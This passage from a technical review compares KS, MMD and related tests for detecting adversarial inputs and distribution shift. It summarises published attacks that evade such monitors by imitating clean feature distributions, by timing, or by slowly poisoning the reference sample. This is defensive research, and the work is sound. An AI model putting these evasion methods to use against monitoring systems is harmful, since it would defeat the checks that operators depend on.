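MMD takes much more computation than a KS test, which only has to sort the values. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, MMD compares about 2 million pairs, and with 10,000 it compares about 200 million. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* limited exact MMD to 3,000 rows at a time, although its table had 137.5 million.

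The test used random Fourier features, which replaced the kernel with a few hundred random waves. It computed the average height of each wave over the inputs in each sample, then compared the averages. This made the running time grow in proportion to the number of inputs instead of its square. On a computing cluster, each comparison took 2.7 to 5.6 seconds.

Fitting a kernel also requires extra data. Using the same inputs to choose SAMMD's parameters and calculate its p-value would make chance differences look significant. Gao and colleagues therefore fitted the kernel on 500 images from each sample and ran the test on different images. A defender would need to collect about 1,000 incoming images to test a batch of 500. The classifier two-sample test has the same drawback, since the half of the data used for training can't be used for the test.

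Fitting also takes time. Gao and colleagues compared the methods by preparing each one on 500 images from each sample and then running 100 tests. SAMMD took 12.5 seconds, MMD with a fixed kernel took 1.2 seconds, and one of the classifier tests took 161 seconds.

USAD needs no fitted kernel, but PCD has to run the classifier on 200 noisy copies of every image. Testing a batch of 50 ImageNet photographs took 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for VD alone. Even 0.77 seconds is fast enough for many monitors. A defender could also run VD on every batch and use PCD only for doubtful cases.

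Access to the network's internal features is a harder requirement to meet. A company that runs its own model has this access, but an outside customer usually does not and would need a method such as KS(conf).

### When do KS tests do as well?

Rabanser and colleagues found that running many KS tests with a Bonferroni correction worked about as well as MMD across all their simulated shifts. *MAGDiff* (2023), which uses a network's internal activity to detect shifts, notes that MMD handles many dimensions more directly but is not necessarily more successful.

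This is plausible when a shift changes the distribution of individual numbers, as noise, missing classes and FGSM often do to softmax outputs. Testing each output separately then misses little. Separate testing fails when only the relationships between features change, as in the MIXED data streams. If an attack barely changes the chosen numbers, neither test helps much, as with the pixel-based tests on CIFAR-10.

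The MMD test in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison also used a Gaussian kernel, with the median distance as its bandwidth. Gao and colleagues later blamed this kind of untuned kernel for the early failures of MMD tests, so the comparison's finding may not apply to newer versions of the test.

However, a better choice of statistic would also help the KS test. Suppose a classifier has 64 internal features that are independent and normally distributed, and an attack raises the standard deviation of each by 10%. For any single feature, D is only 0.023, and the KS test needs about 7,000 images in each sample for a 50% chance of detecting the attack, or 15,000 after correcting for 64 tests. If the defender instead monitors each image's distance from the average clean image in feature space, D is about 0.41, and 22 images in each sample are enough for the same chance. Real features are correlated,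 so the gain would probably be smaller.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) includes a test of this sort among its baselines. The test computes each input's Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data while allowing for correlations between features, and uses a KS test to compare the scores.

Matching USAD on very small batches would still be hard with a KS test. With ten images in each sample, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level only if D is at least 0.7. An unlimited reference sample would lower that threshold to about 0.41, but the test would detect nearly every batch only if the monitored statistic separated clean and attacked images by much more than 0.41.

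## What happens when the attacker takes the test into account?

An attacker who knows which statistic the defender monitors can often keep its distribution close to its distribution on clean inputs, and detection rates then fall towards the false alarm rate. Such an attack must fool the model within a limit on perturbation size, as an ordinary attack does, and also make the whole batch pass the test.

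The test still protects the model to the extent that evading it makes the attack harder. Attackers might need larger perturbations or succeed less often, or evading the test might add almost no difficulty.

A KS test constrains the attacker fairly loosely. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the threshold is 0.061. If the attacker reduces the true D to 0.03, the observed gap at the point where the true distributions differ most exceeds the threshold in only about 8% of batches, so a rough imitation of normal data is usually enough to pass the test.

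### Ten detectors, re-examined

Carlini and Wagner designed a separate attack for each of ten detectors from seven papers, and all ten detectors failed. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the images that evaded the detectors looked the same as the originals.

The MMD test that Grosse and colleagues had proposed failed even against an attack that was not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than FGSM, one that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The test did not detect a set of 100 adversarial images, or 10,000 from CIFAR-10. This failure shows that results on FGSM can make a detector look much better than it is, but it is not evidence about adaptive attackers. Grosse and colleagues later added a note to their paper accepting that attacks of this kind defeat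 their approach.

Another of the ten detectors scored how typical an image's internal features were of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored higher than their originals. A KS test could in principle detect this, since it responds to shifts in either direction. But an attacker who can push a score past its normal level can probably also stop at that level. Carlini and Wagner similarly consider a network's reported confidence, which KS(conf) monitors, easy for an attacker to control.

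Their results also show that one failed attack doesn't prove a detector is secure. One detector used dropout, running the network many times with random parts switched off, and measured how much the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from their first tailored attack, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time.

### Imitating natural data inside the network

In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) designed the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) to produce a batch of adversarial images that look like natural data at every layer of the network. In their main experiment, the attacker had full access to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and could change each pixel by up to 0.03, or about 8/255.

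The defender ran an MMD test on each layer's features, and also ran SAMMD, the tuned version of MMD that Gao and colleagues had designed for adversarial examples. Every image in each batch of 100 was adversarial:

| Attack | Images given the chosen wrong label | Batches flagged at the best layer | Batches flagged by SAMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack (PGD) | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitating the second-to-last layer only | about 100% | up to 100% | 1% |
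| Imitating every layer (SIA) | 97% | 3% | under 1% |

The 3% is no better than chance, since the tests also flagged up to 5% of clean batches. Results were similar for five other combinations of network and dataset, where 94% to 100% of the attacks succeeded and no layer's test flagged more than 9% of batches of 100.

Gao and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack on SAMMD themselves and reported that it was secure. Zhou and colleagues now report that their newer detector, USAD, withstands a well-designed adaptive attack. SAMMD's history is a good reason to wait until other researchers have tried to break USAD before relying on that result.

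The constraint made the attack less successful. When the attack gave little weight to imitation, all the images fooled the network and SAMMD flagged 20% of batches of 300. When it gave imitation a lot of weight, SAMMD flagged only 0.3% of batches, but the success rate fell to 58%. The 97% in the table comes from an intermediate setting, where SAMMD flagged 6% of batches of 300.

Kaya and colleagues also tried an older attack that makes each adversarial image copy the features of one natural image. Other researchers had used it to evade detectors that examine images one at a time. But when images were tested in batches of 100, MMD tests on most of the network's layers detected the attack over 60% of the time. The images looked ordinary individually but had an unusual distribution as a group. Batch tests can detect that difference, but they lose this advantage when the attacker plans the whole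 batch together.

SIA also defeated two detectors of ordinary distribution shift. One used a classifier two-sample test to detect when photographs of Boeing 747s replaced those of Boeing 737s. The other used MMD to detect simulated snow. Both flagged every batch of 100 images before the attack and none afterwards, even when the batches contained 300 images. The aircraft case was easier for the attacker because the altered photographs only had to pass the test, without also fooling a classifier.

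### Where the imitation broke down

Larger samples made SIA easier to detect. With 2,000 adversarial examples, half for tuning its kernel and half for the test, SAMMD detected SIA 78% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4%. The best single-layer test detected it only 27% of the time. For standard attacks, 50 examples were enough to detect the attack every time.

Attackers who had no access to the defender's network and built the attack on a substitute also did worse. When both networks were ResNet-50s, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 46%, and the best layer's test detected 84% of batches of 100. The 84% overstates what a defender could expect, because the defender would not know in advance which layer would do best. The average detection rate across layers was 20%, and with batches of 50 even the best layer's test detected only 19%.

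SIA was still much harder to detect than PGD, a standard attack, built on the same substitute. When PGD had a similar success rate, the test detected it in every batch of 50 at the best layer. Grosse and colleagues had also found that attacks built on a substitute model were easier to detect than those built with full access.

### How far does this carry over to KS tests?

Kaya and colleagues used MMD and classifier tests, so any conclusion about KS tests is an inference, though a strong one if the attacker knows the monitored statistic. KS tests on softmax outputs monitor ten numbers, and KS(conf) monitors one. Imitating those distributions should be much easier than imitating every layer of a network. The softmax outputs also depend only on the last layer, so adversarial images that exactly matched natural ones at that layer would have the same softmax distributions. D would then be zero,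 and a larger batch would not help.

In practice the match was only approximate, and a batch can pass an MMD test while still differing in some way that a KS test would detect. Kaya and colleagues checked whether SIA, which targets only MMD, also evades classifier two-sample tests run on each layer's features. These tests detected at most 6% of batches of 300, so evading one test largely meant evading the other when both used the same features.

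The inference is weaker for a statistic that the attacker did not imitate. Kaya and colleagues also tried SIA on published detectors that score one image at a time. A defender could use any such score as the monitored statistic in a KS test. As with the Benford's law detector, the published detection rates imply a rough lower limit on D, and the 3.7/D² rule then gives the most images that a KS test should need for an even chance of an alarm:

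| Score for each image | Smallest D, PGD | Images a side | Smallest D, SIA | Images a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of similar natural images | 0.55 | 12 | 0.05 | 1,300 |
| Stability of the outputs under random noise | 0.39 | 24 | 0.27 | 51 |
| Nearest neighbours at several layers | 0.22 | 79 | 0.18 | 110 |

The experiment used 500 clean and 500 attacked images, so a KS statistic must exceed 0.086 to be significant at the 5% level. A KS test on either of the last two scores would therefore have detected the attack, even though SIA evaded every MMD test. The density score's KS statistic of 0.05 could be due to chance.

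On single images, these detectors were almost useless against SIA. To catch 95% of the attacked images, they also had to flag about 90% of the clean ones. But a difference too small to identify a single attacked image can still be obvious across a batch of them.

This doesn't make the scores safe, because the attacker was not trying to evade them. The noise-based score comes from a test on a network's logits, the values it computes just before the softmax. That test detected 99% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 1% false alarm rate, but *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) presented an attack that bypasses it by imitating the logits of normal inputs. The attack is a close analogue of evading a KS test on a model's outputs, which suggests that outputs are a poor choice to monitor when the attacker knows about the monitor.

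### A direct measurement, on malware

In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) trained a network on 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs, each described by 2,381 numbers. They then altered the numbers for malware so that the network would label it harmless, and measured the KS distance between the network's malware probabilities before and after the change. They changed only the numbers, so the results don't show that working programs with those numbers exist.

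Some versions of the attack had an added constraint meant to keep the altered malware similar to the original. The KL constraint kept the relative sizes of each program's features similar, and the ℓ₂ constraint kept the features themselves close to their original values. The MMD constraint kept the distribution of features similar across a whole batch. The table shows the results for an iterated version of FGSM with very small changes:

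| Constraint | D | Malware labelled harmless | Inputs a side for about even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 3.1% | 11,000 |
| KL | 0.016 | 3.1% | 15,000 |
| ℓ₂ | 0.012 | 3.1% | 25,000 |
| MMD, polynomial kernel | 0.045 | 3.3% | 1,800 |
| MMD, linear or Gaussian kernel | 0.087 | 3.7% | 490 |

The KL and ℓ₂ constraints lowered D, but the MMD constraint raised it almost fivefold. One likely reason is that the MMD constraint applied to the programs' features, while the KS distance measured differences in the network's outputs, which can move even when the features stay similar overall. With PGD, the linear and Gaussian MMD constraints left D at 0.018, the same as with no constraint, so the rise may also depend on how the attack searches for changes.

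The reductions in D are less impressive than they look, because the attacks succeeded only 3% of the time, and some of those successes were probably malware that the network would have missed anyway. When Acharya and Zhang allowed much larger changes, the attack without a constraint succeeded 72% of the time. With the ℓ₂ constraint, which hid the attack best, success never rose above about 3.5%.

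They did not report D for the larger changes, but it was at least 0.69, because at most about 3% of the original malware had a malware probability below 0.5, compared with 72% of the altered malware. No constraint could have hidden this difference, because the test compared altered malware with original malware, and a successful attack by definition changes those probabilities a lot.

A defender can't normally make that comparison, because programs arrive without labels. A realistic monitor would compare all incoming programs with a normal mixture of harmless and malicious ones. If 5% of programs were malware and the same attack altered all of it, D could be as low as 0.035, and the test would need about 3,100 programs in each sample for an even chance of an alarm. The attacker's target would also change, because altered malware would only need to look like the harmless programs that already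 make up most of the traffic.

### An attack on a kernel test that failed

Kaleche (August 2026) found a more encouraging result for defenders in *How fine a change can moments see?*, which used embeddings of news articles and forum posts in windows of 200. The attacker altered the embeddings directly, trying to change the shape of the cloud they form while keeping several of the defender's statistics normal.

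These included the mean, the covariance, the distances between neighbouring points, and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. A second version of the attack also tried to keep MMD normal. The table gives the probability that each detector scored an attacked window as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Detector | Attack that ignored MMD | Attack that also targeted MMD |
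|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Distances between neighbours | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Kurtosis | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| KS test on distance from the centre | 0.95 | not reported |
| MMD | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the attacker targeted MMD, the test still separated attacked from clean windows perfectly. This attack also disturbed the covariance, which the first version had kept almost normal.

The KS test used each embedding's distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for correlations between features. It did well even though the attacker had matched the kurtosis, which is an average based on the same distances, because the test compares their whole distribution. On a simpler attack that preserved only the mean and covariance, the KS test detected every attacked window at a 1% false alarm rate and took 0.15 milliseconds per window, compared with 1.01 milliseconds for MMD. But neither attack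 targeted the KS test, and Kaleche expects that an attacker who targeted it could evade it.

### Why did one attack succeed and the other fail?

Kaya and colleagues' attacker only needed wrong labels. If an adversarial picture of a ship produces the internal features of a normal horse picture, the network will label it a horse, so the same change that causes the error also helps to evade the test. Kaleche's attacker instead wanted to change the distribution of the embeddings, which is what MMD measures, so succeeding made the attack easier to detect.

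The kernels differed too. Kaleche set the bandwidth to suit the size of the change. On the simpler attack, MMD scored only 0.60 with the usual median bandwidth, but 1.00 with a quarter of the median or less. The layer-by-layer tests in Kaya and colleagues' study used the median rule, which may have made them easier to evade. Bandwidth can't be the whole explanation, because SAMMD tunes its kernel and did no better on batches of 100.

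Kaleche tried only one way of searching for the attack, with a fixed amount of computation, and says that this does not prove evasion impossible. The dropout detector would also have seemed to withstand Carlini and Wagner if they had stopped after their first attempt.

Kaya and colleagues' study applies more closely to defending an image classifier, and its results are discouraging. Kaleche's study is more relevant when the change in distribution is itself the harm, for example when someone floods a document collection with near-identical texts.

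### Keeping the statistic secret

A defender might hide the monitored statistic, for instance by running the KS tests on random projections that only the defender knows. Carlini and Wagner found that hiding a detector's details helped little. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, could beat the detector that scored how typical an image's features were. The attack worked as well as one with full knowledge and needed no larger changes to the images. For another detector, 84% of the adversarial examples built against one copy also fooled a second copy trained on different data. Slightly larger changes raised this to 98%.

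However, these attackers knew what kind of statistic the detector used and lacked only its fitted values. A secret projection would hide more, because an attacker who knows all 32 projections of an image can alter the image without changing them, as in the earlier example, but can't do this deliberately without knowing them.

Keeping a statistic secret does not make it more sensitive, though. Random projections of pixels barely respond to FGSM, even when the attacker makes no attempt to evade them. Projections of a network's internal features would probably work better. To be sure of evading every possible projection, an attacker would have to match the joint distribution of those features, because two distributions that agree on every one-dimensional projection are identical. SIA takes roughly this approach and matched the features closely enough to evade tests on a few hundred images. Secret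 projections should therefore stop an attacker who matches only a few known statistics, but probably not one who imitates the features of whole layers.

The evidence for randomness as a defense is stronger than the evidence for secrecy. Carlini and Wagner found the dropout detector the hardest to beat. On CIFAR-10, an attack on it needed changes about five times as large, although people still could not see them. Dropout randomizes how the network processes each image, whereas a random projection is applied to the result. In the table of single-image scores, the score based on random noise also kept the largest difference under SIA. A defender might therefore do better to run the KS test on a measure of instability under noise than on confidence, although this requires running the model several times for each input.

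### Combining several statistics

Running several tests helps against an attacker who prepares for only some of them. When Kaya and colleagues' attack imitated natural data only at the fifth layer, a test there flagged 3% of batches, while a test at the fourteenth layer flagged 100%. But when the attack covered every layer, combining the p-values from all layers detected no more than the best single-layer test did.

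Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, found the same pattern with six tests, including several versions of MMD and two classifier tests. They took two different sets of data, such as photographs of cats and dogs, and altered one slightly so that the tests would judge the two to be the same. Using all the tests together sometimes worked against an attack on one of them, but almost always failed against an attack on all of them. For a defender using KS tests, each extra statistic would also make every individual test less sensitive, because the Bonferroni correction sets a stricter threshold as tests are added.

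The choice of statistics probably matters more than their number. In Kaleche's experiment, trying to pass the MMD test made the attack easy to detect with the covariance test. Statistics that require conflicting changes from the attacker are more useful than several that one change can satisfy.

Xu and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which the defender trains a test's kernel on batches designed to evade the test. They report that this made tests much more robust. A KS test has no kernel to train, but a defender could similarly train the function that computes the monitored statistic. The experiments by Xu and colleagues do not show how well that would work.

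The defender can also make the model harder to fool. Training the network to resist adversarial examples lowered SIA's success rate to 42% and raised SAMMD's detection rate on batches of 300 from 6% to 37%. Raising the perturbation limit from 0.03 to 0.07 brought SIA's success rate back up to 82%, and SAMMD detected 46% of batches.

### Using larger batches

More data helps whenever the attacker imitates normal data imperfectly, as SAMMD's recovery to 78% shows. This gain is hard to use in practice. Every image in that experiment was adversarial, but a careful attacker can imitate normal data and also mix adversarial inputs with normal ones.

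Suppose imitation lowers a KS test's D to 0.1 when the whole batch is adversarial. If the attacker also makes only one input in ten adversarial, D falls to 0.01 and the test needs about 37,000 inputs in each sample instead of 370. The model then receives 3,700 adversarial examples before the batch is full.

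## What goes wrong when the test runs continuously?

A monitor can raise a false alarm each time it tests a new batch. If a defender tests 30 independent clean batches at α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Hourly tests would produce about 440 false alarms a year.

This figure assumes that the tests are independent. But defenders usually compare every batch with the same reference sample, which makes the results dependent, as *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* points out. The average is still 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the alarms tend to be concentrated among defenders whose reference samples happen to be unusual, and other defenders may get none.

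A stricter α solves much of the problem, and it costs less than one might expect because the threshold for D rises slowly as α falls:

| Goal for daily tests on clean data | α for each test | D needed with 1,000 inputs a side | Data needed to detect the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 false alarms a year | 0.05 | 0.061 | 1.0 times |
| One false alarm a year on average | 0.0027 | 0.081 | 1.8 times |
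| At most a 5% chance of any in 30 days | 0.0017 | 0.084 | 1.9 times |
| At most a 5% chance of any in a year | 0.00014 | 0.098 | 2.6 times |

### Counting false alarms over 30 days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms in simulated 30-day periods, using a dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features such as age. Each day's batch of 50 to 500 rows came from the same data as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, over five repetitions:

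| Detector | 50 rows | 100 rows | 200 rows | 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, is calculated from the shares of values in ten bins and compared with a fixed threshold. In small batches, it exceeds that threshold by chance almost every day. The KS tests raised only 11 false alarms in 1,500 clean days across all ten batch sizes, a rate of 0.7%.

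These numbers probably describe only KS tests with a Bonferroni correction. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the reported results with and without it are identical at every batch size. Without a correction, 14 independent tests at α = 0.05 would raise an alarm on about half of all clean days.

The MMD results suggest what happened. MMD gives one p-value per batch, so at α = 0.05 it should have raised an alarm on about 75 of the 1,500 days, but it did so on only nine. The stricter cut-off may therefore have applied to every run. (The study gives that cut-off as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036.)

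Singh also added a gradual shift in age over ten days. When the shift reached 20 years, the KS tests raised an alarm on 90% of days, more than any other detector, and the first alarm came after two days on average. When it reached five years, they raised an alarm on 30% of days, and the first came after 7.4 days. MMD with its default settings detected none of these shifts.

A real monitor would probably raise more false alarms than this, because the simulated batches included no natural changes, such as those caused by weekends, new users or software updates.

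### Checking after every input

Some developers repeat the test as each new value arrives instead of waiting for a full batch. This practice, known as peeking, severely inflates the false alarm rate. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, saw developers at Netflix do this with standard tests to catch faults sooner, and warn that it can cause an unacceptable number of false alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found the same problem with a standard confidence bound on an average. The bound's error rate was 10% for a single use, but quickly rose above that under continuous monitoring.

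A sequential test avoids this problem. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines it as a test whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, no matter how long it runs or when the defender stops it.

One way to build such a test is to divide α among all future checks, for example by giving the kth check a false alarm rate of 6α/(π²k²). Over infinitely many checks, these rates add up to exactly α because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. This method also works for daily batches. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 inputs in each sample, the threshold for D would be 0.065 on the first day, 0.105 on day 30 and 0.126 after a year.

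Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, derived a tighter bound for checks after every input. With probability at least 1 − α, the empirical distribution function of n values never differs from the true one by more than

0.85 · √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 · ln(1612/α)) / n)

at any n, where e is about 2.718. For α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is 0.087, compared with 0.043 for a single check. The bound stays about twice as wide over a very long period, because ln ln(en) grows extremely slowly. Twice the width means about four times as much data to detect the same gap, if the reference sample is very large.

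Lindon and colleagues turned this bound into a two-sample test for Netflix, which tries new versions of its software on a small group of users. In one trial, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that films were taking longer to start. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing. The company's existing tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) derives another sequential KS test using a different method.

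In a software trial, the test and the change start together, but an attack can start after months of clean traffic. If the test pools every input since it was switched on, the earlier clean inputs dilute the attack. Suppose every input is adversarial once the attack starts, and Dₐ, the distance for a fully attacked batch, is 0.5. With an unlimited reference sample, the test would need about 30 attacked inputs to detect the attack if both started together, but about 1,800 if it had already pooled 100,000 clean inputs.

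Fresh batches with a stricter α avoid this dilution. Another option is a procedure designed for changes that begin at an unknown time. *Sequential nonparametric tests for a change in distribution* (2016) adapts the KS test in this way for radiation monitoring, where the aim is to detect an unusual source quickly without too many false alarms.

All these guarantees assume that clean inputs are independent draws, but consecutive video frames and repeated queries from one user are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues list shift detection in such correlated streams as an open problem.

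### Real differences that do no harm

After chance alarms are controlled, real but unimportant differences still raise alarms, and do so more often as the samples grow. With a million inputs in each sample, the threshold is 0.0019, so a change of 0.2 percentage points can raise an alarm.

An alarm of this kind revealed the harmless difference between the sixes in MNIST's official training and test sets. Rabanser and colleagues expected no shift between the two sets, but their detectors found one. The researchers then looked at the images that a classifier ranked as most characteristic of the difference, and many were sixes.

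The p-value for the sixes is tiny partly because there are so many images. The official training and test sets contain about 5,900 and 960 sixes, and with samples of that size, such a p-value corresponds to a D of only about 0.12 at the most affected pixel. Even so, a defender who used the training set as a reference sample could get an alarm from ordinary digits.

Rabanser and colleagues found another harmless shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. They used photographs from one half of the rotation as the reference and those from the other half as incoming data. The tests clearly detected the change of angle, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views.

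Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that false alarms of this kind waste effort on checking labels and make people trust the monitor less. An earlier method of theirs monitors only the share of inputs close to the classifier's decision boundary. It raised fewer false alarms than a method that compared the features' distributions, and performed about as well as one that had all the correct labels. But they warn that an attacker could learn how the method works and evade it.

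A defender could also set a minimum difference worth acting on. Lindon and colleagues compute a confidence interval for D and let developers choose a tolerance below which a difference doesn't matter. If a monitor raised an alarm only when the whole interval was above the tolerance, more data would no longer produce alarms about trivial shifts.

The tolerance lets an attacker send some adversarial inputs indefinitely without raising an alarm. If the tolerance is 0.05 and Dₐ is 0.5, those inputs could make up a tenth of all traffic. The harm from a shift also depends on what the altered inputs do, which D does not measure.

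### An alarm at every position

KS tests raised an alarm every time they ran on a production table that feeds the recommendation system of the retailer Trendyol, whether or not anything of interest had changed. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* describes how the Trendyol team added an artificial label to each row and changed the labeling rule partway through, leaving the other columns as they were. The team divided the table into 50 consecutive blocks and compared 11 columns of each block with a fixed reference sample.

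The experiment used eight versions of the change, which differed in strength and in how suddenly the rule changed. In every version, the KS tests with a Bonferroni correction raised an alarm for all 50 blocks. The largest D was almost unrelated to the size of the change, with a correlation of −0.085.

Two identifier columns caused the problem, one with about 5.9 million distinct values and the other with about 183,000. They produced a D of about 0.20 throughout, while the altered label produced only about 0.06. With 10,000 reference rows and 20,000 rows from each block, the corrected threshold was about 0.021, so the label alone could have raised an alarm, but the identifiers had already raised one.

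The sampling probably contributed, because the KS tests used the first 10,000 rows of the reference table and the first 20,000 of each block instead of random rows. If a company numbers its sellers in the order they join, for example, rows from different parts of a table can have very different seller numbers even when customers behave the same way. The experiment did not separate the effect of the identifiers from the effect of the sampling. The team recommends removing the identifier columns or sampling the reference table and the blocks the same way.

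Two other tests also failed. KS tests on random projections raised an alarm for every block, and exact MMD did so for 98% of the blocks without an added change. The fast approximation of MMD did much better. When the change was strong, it detected 80% of the affected blocks and raised an alarm for 3% of the others.

That comparison slightly favors the approximation, because the team had set its threshold using 29 blocks from before the change. Setting a threshold for each column in the same way might have helped the KS tests, since the identifiers would then have triggered an alarm only when their D was higher than usual. A single threshold for the largest D would not have helped, because the largest values came mostly from the identifiers.

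Even the calibrated test detected none of the weak changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels. All the tests also spiked at one block before the team added any change. The team attributes the spike to ordinary daily traffic patterns.

### Changes hidden by their timing

A monitor can also miss a change because of its timing. Many monitors compare two windows of time, such as yesterday's inputs and today's. Hinder and colleagues proved that such a detector misses exactly those changes that leave the average distribution the same in both windows of every pair it compares. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so sampling noise is not the cause. It also assumes a distance that is zero only for identical distributions, so it applies to the KS distance for a single monitored statistic.

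Suppose a monitor compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before. If an attacker sends adversarial inputs between 2 and 3 a.m. every day, every 24-hour window contains the same share of them. D is then close to zero, even though the traffic at 2:30 a.m. is very different from the traffic at noon. The monitor may detect the attack when it begins, because only the later window contains it. After two days, both windows contain it, and the monitor can no longer detect it.

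What a detector misses depends on how it chooses its windows:

| Reference window | Changes it misses |
|---|---|
| The period just before the current window, of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window |
| A fixed initial period | Any pattern that repeats once per window and has the same average as the initial period |
| Everything since the start | Any pattern confined to the initial period, if the data then stay constant at its average |

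A clean, fixed reference sample gives much better protection. It contains no adversarial inputs, so the attack would disappear from the comparison only if the average adversarial share in later windows were also zero. Timing alone therefore can't hide an attack that changes the monitored statistic.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theorem with streams of 1,000 points and current windows of 100. They used a permutation test based on MMD and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, over 500 runs. For a periodic change, the table shows the range that contained the middle 80% of these p-values:

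| Reference window | Smallest p-value in the stream |
|---|---|
| Preceding 100 points | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Fixed, first 100 points | 0.28 to 0.63 |
| Fixed, first 150 points | 0.00 |
| Growing, starting with 100 or 150 points | 0.00 |

Lengthening the fixed window from 100 to 150 points fully revealed the change, because the longer window no longer contained a balanced share of the pattern.

The high p-values are odd, because a monitor that runs hundreds of tests on clean data should get some low ones by chance. Each window here contained almost exactly the same mixture, so the windows were probably more alike than random samples would be. A defender who tracked p-values over time might notice that they never fell.

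Using several window lengths also makes a change harder to hide, because it must average out over all of them. If one monitor compares consecutive 24-hour windows and another compares consecutive 7-hour windows, a pattern must repeat every hour to avoid detection by both.

The same blind spot can prevent false alarms. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure follows daily and weekly cycles. One-day windows flagged every weekend, while one-week windows flagged mostly the leak. An operator can therefore match the window to a cycle that should not raise an alarm, but an attacker who follows the same cycle also becomes harder to detect.

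### When live data enter the reference sample

A fixed reference sample becomes outdated as normal traffic changes, so a defender may want to replace it with recent inputs. If some of those inputs are adversarial, the monitor begins to treat the attack as normal.

Suppose a share ρ of the reference sample is adversarial, and a share π of the incoming data. If the clean and adversarial inputs otherwise have the same distributions as before, the distance is

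D = |π − ρ| · Dₐ

When the reference and the batch contain the same share of adversarial inputs, D is zero and the test cannot detect the attack, however much data it has. A contaminated reference can also cause an alarm when the attack stops, because with ρ at 10%, a completely clean batch gives a D of 0.1 · Dₐ.

An attacker can exploit regular updates to the reference sample by adding adversarial inputs gradually. Suppose the defender replaces the reference sample with each batch that passes the test, and the attacker raises the adversarial share by two percentage points each time. If Dₐ is 0.5, D is only 0.01 in each comparison, a difference that a test with 1,000 inputs per sample will almost never detect. After 25 updates, half the traffic is adversarial. D measured against the original reference sample would be 0.25, about four times the threshold.

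*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes related attacks on systems that retrain themselves when a detector reports a change. An attacker can inject a cluster of false data to cause an alarm, and the system then learns from the attacker's examples. An attacker can also inject false data during a real change to slow or prevent the retraining the system needs.

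They tried such attacks on 12 data streams with five existing detectors, none of them the KS test. In one experiment they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. At 5% or 10%, the systems' accuracy fell but remained acceptable. At higher rates, it often approached random guessing. Accuracy fell much less with their own detector, which learns to give suspicious examples less weight.

This is indirect evidence about KS monitors, because they usually compare inputs without labels. But retraining after a KS alarm would carry a similar risk, since the test can't distinguish a genuine change from one an attacker staged.

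Sethi and Kantardzic also warn that attackers who know enough about the training data can imitate legitimate inputs perfectly. Once these imitations enter the training data, no retrained classifier can separate them from legitimate inputs using the existing features. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that a defender might accept a model that is slightly easier to fool if attacks on it remain detectable and the system can recover.

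The simplest precaution is to keep the original reference sample and test new inputs against it at least occasionally. This test will also raise alarms when inputs change naturally, but it can reveal a slow attack that was missed because each updated sample already contained some of the attacker's inputs. People should check a random selection of new inputs before adding them to the reference.

### After an alarm

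An alarm does not identify the adversarial inputs or show that accuracy has fallen. The operator can first check which statistic raised the alarm and which way the values moved. This may reveal an obvious cause, such as a faulty camera, a batch of duplicates or a column of identifiers.

After an alarm, testing another batch can help rule out chance. If the reference sample is much larger than the batches, two clean batches in a row will both raise an alarm at α = 0.05 about once in 400. With a smaller reference sample, a repeated alarm is weaker evidence, because the same unusual reference values may have caused both. Waiting for another batch also lets more inputs reach the model.

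To find out whether accuracy has fallen, someone has to label some of the inputs. Suppose the model is normally right 95% of the time, and 10% of the batch is now successful adversarial examples. A random sample of 100 inputs would contain about 15 errors on average instead of 5. If only 1% of the batch were adversarial, the sample would contain about 6, too close to the usual 5 to notice.

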